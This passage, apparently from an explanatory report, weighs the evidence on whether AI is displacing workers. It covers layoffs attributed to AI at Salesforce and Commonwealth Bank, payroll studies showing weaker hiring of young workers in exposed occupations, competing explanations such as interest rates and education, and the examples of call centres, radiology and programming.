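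### Salesforce, Commonwealth Bank and Ford

In September 2025 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the customer-management software company Salesforce, said that AI agents had allowed it to reduce its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of support workers to other jobs. Fortune (2025) included the cuts in a list of AI-linked layoffs. Salesforce sells the agents it credited, so the claim also promotes its product. By May 2026 Fortune was reporting that Benioff would hire 1,000 new graduates to prove that AI won't eliminate entry-level jobs, but those hires would not show that the support jobs had come back.

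In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it no longer needed 45 customer service workers because a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Their union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed and let the workers keep their jobs. The case is small, but it is the only one of the four in which an outside party seriously challenged the employer's figures.

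Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted in 2025 that AI would replace about half of America's white-collar workers. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026) reported in July that Ford had since hired several hundred engineers because the quality of its automated tools still depended on people with deep technical knowledge. This second-hand account suggests that the tools enhance expert work, but it doesn't refute Farley's forecast, which covered the whole country over a longer period. Ford has about 170,000 employees and could hire several hundred engineers while cutting other office jobs.

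Wallstreetcn also writes that about half of the companies that cut support staff because of AI now plan to hire people again. It names no source, and Klarna's experience shows that people use the word "rehiring" loosely. The word could describe a company that replaced five hundred people and then hired only fifty.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

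The count includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. It misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, so it would miss most of what happened at Klarna. It also includes layoffs that companies falsely attributed to AI. Sam Altman told an Indian television channel in February 2026 that there was some AI washing, with companies "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", and some real displacement, but that he didn't know the proportions.

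Companies have a motive for AI washing. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, thinks some of them blame AI for shrinking profits that really come from their failure to deal with cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*). But employers may play down AI's role to avoid angering staff and customers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said earlier in 2025 that AI would allow the company to manage with fewer people. When Amazon cut 14,000 jobs that October, he said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least".

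The reasons employers give for job cuts seem to change faster than the technology does. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In October they cited it for 1,265, a fall of 97%. Models improved over those months, so declining capability can't be the reason. A few large employers may have finished their cuts, or employers may have found AI a less attractive explanation. Companies have attributed more of their 2026 cuts to market and economic conditions than to AI.

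Andy Challenger, who works at the firm, points out that AI can also lead to layoffs when a company cuts staff to pay for it, even if AI can't do their work. If a company lays off 100 people to buy computing power and abandons their projects, AI has contributed to the layoffs without replacing anyone. These layoffs aren't substitution by the definition used here, but citing AI as a reason for them isn't a false excuse.

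Outsiders need to know what happened to the work to tell whether a company replaced staff with software or used it as a pretext for job cuts. Suppose a bank has 100 agents who answer 10,000 enquiries a week. It installs a chatbot and cuts 40 of them. If customers still send 10,000 enquiries and the chatbot settles 4,000, it has replaced 40 people. If the bank has lost customers and receives only 6,000 enquiries, the chatbot may have done nothing. The remaining 60 agents handle 100 enquiries each in both cases, so staffing figures alone can't show which one occurred. The bank would have to publish the total number of enquiries and how many the chatbot settled without help.

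A company's claim that software replaced workers is also more credible if the software was already doing the work before the layoffs, and if the company cut the jobs that involved that work rather than a similar share of every department. It is less credible if contractors take over the work or the remaining staff start working overtime, as the union said was happening at Commonwealth Bank.

In a survey published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February 2026, nearly 90% of executives in four countries said AI had not affected employment at their companies over the previous three years. That makes widespread, unreported layoffs due to AI unlikely in that period, though the executives may not have counted jobs that AI led them not to advertise.

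### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records can show a fall in hiring that no company announces. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for companies that together employ more than 26 million American workers. It follows a fixed set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and divides occupations into fifths by their exposure to language models.

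| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, other three fifths | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

The study's headline figure is that young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. This figure comes from the first two rows (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Young workers' employment in exposed jobs actually fell by 11%, and nearly half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs.

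The gap has widened, but less than the headline figures suggest, because the study's method changed. The first version, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline after adjusting for events at each company. The current method gives a gap of 15% for that time.

Employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell mostly because companies hired fewer of them. Departures fell at least as much among young workers in these jobs as among those in the least exposed jobs. If AI is the cause, layoff counts will therefore miss most of its effect. The people affected may never learn that a company decided not to advertise a job they would have got.

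Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also used the Anthropic Economic Index to see whether people hand over each occupation's tasks to Claude (automated use) or work on them with it (collaborative use). Where the share of automated use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The link weakened steadily with age. Where more of the use was collaborative, employment of people aged 41 to 49 grew about 2 points more. This is what we would expect if models replaced beginners and enhanced experienced workers, though automated use in the index doesn't always replace paid work.

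### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates usually discourage hiring. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Either could have hurt young office workers even without language models.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed, at companies that have been in the data since 2018.

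| Adjusted for | Gap in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points (could be chance) |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, partly because the jobs that depend most on rates, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. The adjustment is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. But the gap kept widening after rates had levelled off and begun to fall.

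To test the over-hiring explanation, the researchers removed computer occupations, which hardly changed the gap, and then technology companies, which shrank it only slightly. The pandemic also created a boom in exposed jobs more generally. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall look like a correction, but relative employment was back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and then fell about 17 points further.

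Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. The pandemic disrupted the schooling of the young people now looking for graduate jobs, so employers may be hiring fewer of them for that reason. Alternatively, AI may be best at the formal knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. These data don't show which explanation is right.

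Remote work also remains a possible cause of the fall in junior hiring. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that it accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and that fall. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with the ADP data, but did not get the same result.

The 19% figure also isn't a reliable estimate for the whole economy. ADP's customers in the study are mostly larger companies, and some young people may have found work at small firms the study doesn't cover. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it could have been chance. The gaps in the two sources were close in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points,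 but differed in education, health and public administration.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their results early indicators and say they do not prove that AI caused the decline. That caution seems right. Interest rates and over-hiring in the technology sector now seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, and AI may well explain a substantial part of it, but its share could be well under half or nearly all.

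### Evidence from other data and countries

Rogelberg reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no significant change through March 2026 in the mix of occupations or the length of unemployment. This seems to contradict the payroll study. The finding comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households.

Both studies can be right. If a company hires four senior programmers instead of four junior ones, the mix of occupations stays the same. Someone who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer either. The survey is also too small to track young people in particular occupations precisely. The Budget Lab found no unusual overall change to attribute to AI or interest rates, although two opposite effects could have cancelled out.

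Results from abroad are mixed. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This resembles the American pattern, even though French employment law is very different. Interest rates also rose in Europe in 2022, so they remain a possible cause. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure, which suggests a general slowdown.

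Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had more direct data on who was using AI. For their 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared chatbot users with similar non-users. Higher interest rates would affect both groups, so they are less likely to distort this comparison than one between occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than a percent or two.

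The surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, and users saved only about 3% of their working time, so large effects on employment would have been surprising. The result is good evidence against claims that chatbots had already transformed work by 2024, but we can't learn much from it about the agents of 2026.

Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs compared companies instead of occupations. Their study covered nearly 22,000 American firms, and Wallstreetcn reports that those spending over $30 per employee a month on AI increased their headcount by 10.2%. AI may have helped them grow, but growing companies also have more money for new software. If they won customers from rivals that spent little on AI, those rivals would have lost jobs.

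Goldman's economists found the opposite when they compared parts of the economy. Outside manufacturing, payrolls grew more slowly and unemployment was higher where more businesses used AI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that in August the economists still described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, Goldman said in a memo that the effects had spread beyond technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services. The Ramp and Goldman results are compatible if the companies that use AI most are taking business from others in the same industry.

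### Call centres, radiologists and programmers

Optimists argue that when work becomes cheaper, demand for it rises enough to keep people employed. In spring 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, cited call-centre work and radiology as occupations that had held steady or grown despite AI. "Lower cost per interaction does not mean fewer interactions," he wrote, as Rogelberg reports.

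The call centre example has since weakened. In October, Revelio Labs reported that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. The timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused the decline, since companies can also move enquiries to websites and apps. Slok may well be right about interactions but wrong about jobs, because enquiries can rise while the work left for staff falls. If customers make 30% more enquiries and software settles half of them, staff handle 35% fewer than before (1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65).

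The fall also understates the change. If employment would otherwise have kept growing by, say, 2% a year, it is now about 10% below that trend.

Radiology has held up much better. The United States has about 10% more radiologists than a decade ago. This is strong evidence against the idea that a job disappears once software can do its best-known task. It is weaker evidence for the demand argument, which requires that software makes scans cheaper and that lower prices lead to more scans. US insurers and government programmes set most of the fees, so a hospital that reads scans faster doesn't necessarily charge less. Ageing patients and wider use of imaging would also have raised demand for radiologists even without software.

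To test the argument properly, researchers would need to compare hospitals that adopted the software early with similar ones that did not. If the early adopters performed more scans and hired more radiologists, the software probably helped create the jobs. If they performed more scans with the same staff, the software may have prevented some hiring, which would be welcome in a profession with a shortage.

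The demand argument should hold up better for programming, because companies often have long lists of software they would like to build. The company that ordered its engineers to double their output ended up with about 50% more people writing code. But young people's employment in software development has fallen, and unemployment among young technology workers now exceeds the rate for all technology workers, according to Lichtenberg. In the first five months of 2026, technology companies laid off more than 115,000 people, compared with 124,000 in all of 2025. Those layoffs include recruiters and salespeople, and companies blamed AI for only some of them.

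The demand argument is about how much work there will be, not who will do it. Suppose a company wants 50% more software, and AI lets each experienced programmer produce 50% more. The company then needs no more experienced programmers. If beginners used to do a fifth of the work, the company may now give that share to AI agents. Beginners would then lose their jobs, even though demand grew as the optimists expected and experienced programmers kept theirs.

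### Experienced workers and beginners

In the customer support experiment, beginners gained the most from AI, yet employment has since fallen mainly among young workers. Both findings can be true, because when a tool helps each beginner solve more problems, a company needs fewer beginners to solve the same number.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI replaces formal knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, but complements knowledge they gain through practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on practice. The result for experienced workers remained after adjusting for education, but the result for young workers was no longer statistically significant. The slower growth among young workers may therefore reflect a weak market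 for graduates in general.

Experience does not protect everyone. In occupations with few graduates, employment varied with exposure among workers up to about age 30, a few years older than in the main results. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that workers aged 35 and over suffered most when they lost their jobs. Displaced workers were taking about five weeks longer to find new work. Employment has therefore been less likely to fall among experienced people in exposed jobs, but those who are laid off may be harmed more than a 23-year-old who can more easily change direction.

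Pay has hardly changed at any age. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs, but their data leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some of these jobs. Employers seem to have changed how many beginners they hire before changing what they pay them.

### How substitution can hide in stable totals

Young workers are a small part of the workforce, so a sharp fall in their employment barely affects the total. They made up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. If young workers are 8% of all workers, those in exposed jobs are about 4.6%, and an 11% fall in their employment lowers total employment by about 0.5%. Employment of young workers in less exposed jobs grew by 10%. If it had grown as fast in the exposed jobs, total employment would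 have been about 1% higher. Total employment in the sample grew by 6% over the same period, enough to hide a loss of that size.

Goldman's national estimate is smaller still. In June 2026, it estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, down from its estimate of 16,000 earlier in the year. At the lower rate, the economy would lose about 130,000 jobs a year, less than 0.1% of American employment and far too small a share to show up in the unemployment rate.

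Jobs that AI creates can also offset those it replaces. Goldman estimates that employment in construction linked to data centres has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, more than the 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI. The two figures measure different things, and the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished. Even if the total number of jobs stays the same, a graphic designer who loses her job to a model is unlikely to become an electrician.

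Employers may also be delaying cuts that AI has already made possible. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by the bank's economist Joseph Briggs that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs. If they do so again, employment could stay steady while models improve and then fall quickly. American payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. One month of losses does not make a recession, but if one came, companies would have weak sales and capable models at the same time, making it even harder to tell which layoffs were due to AI.
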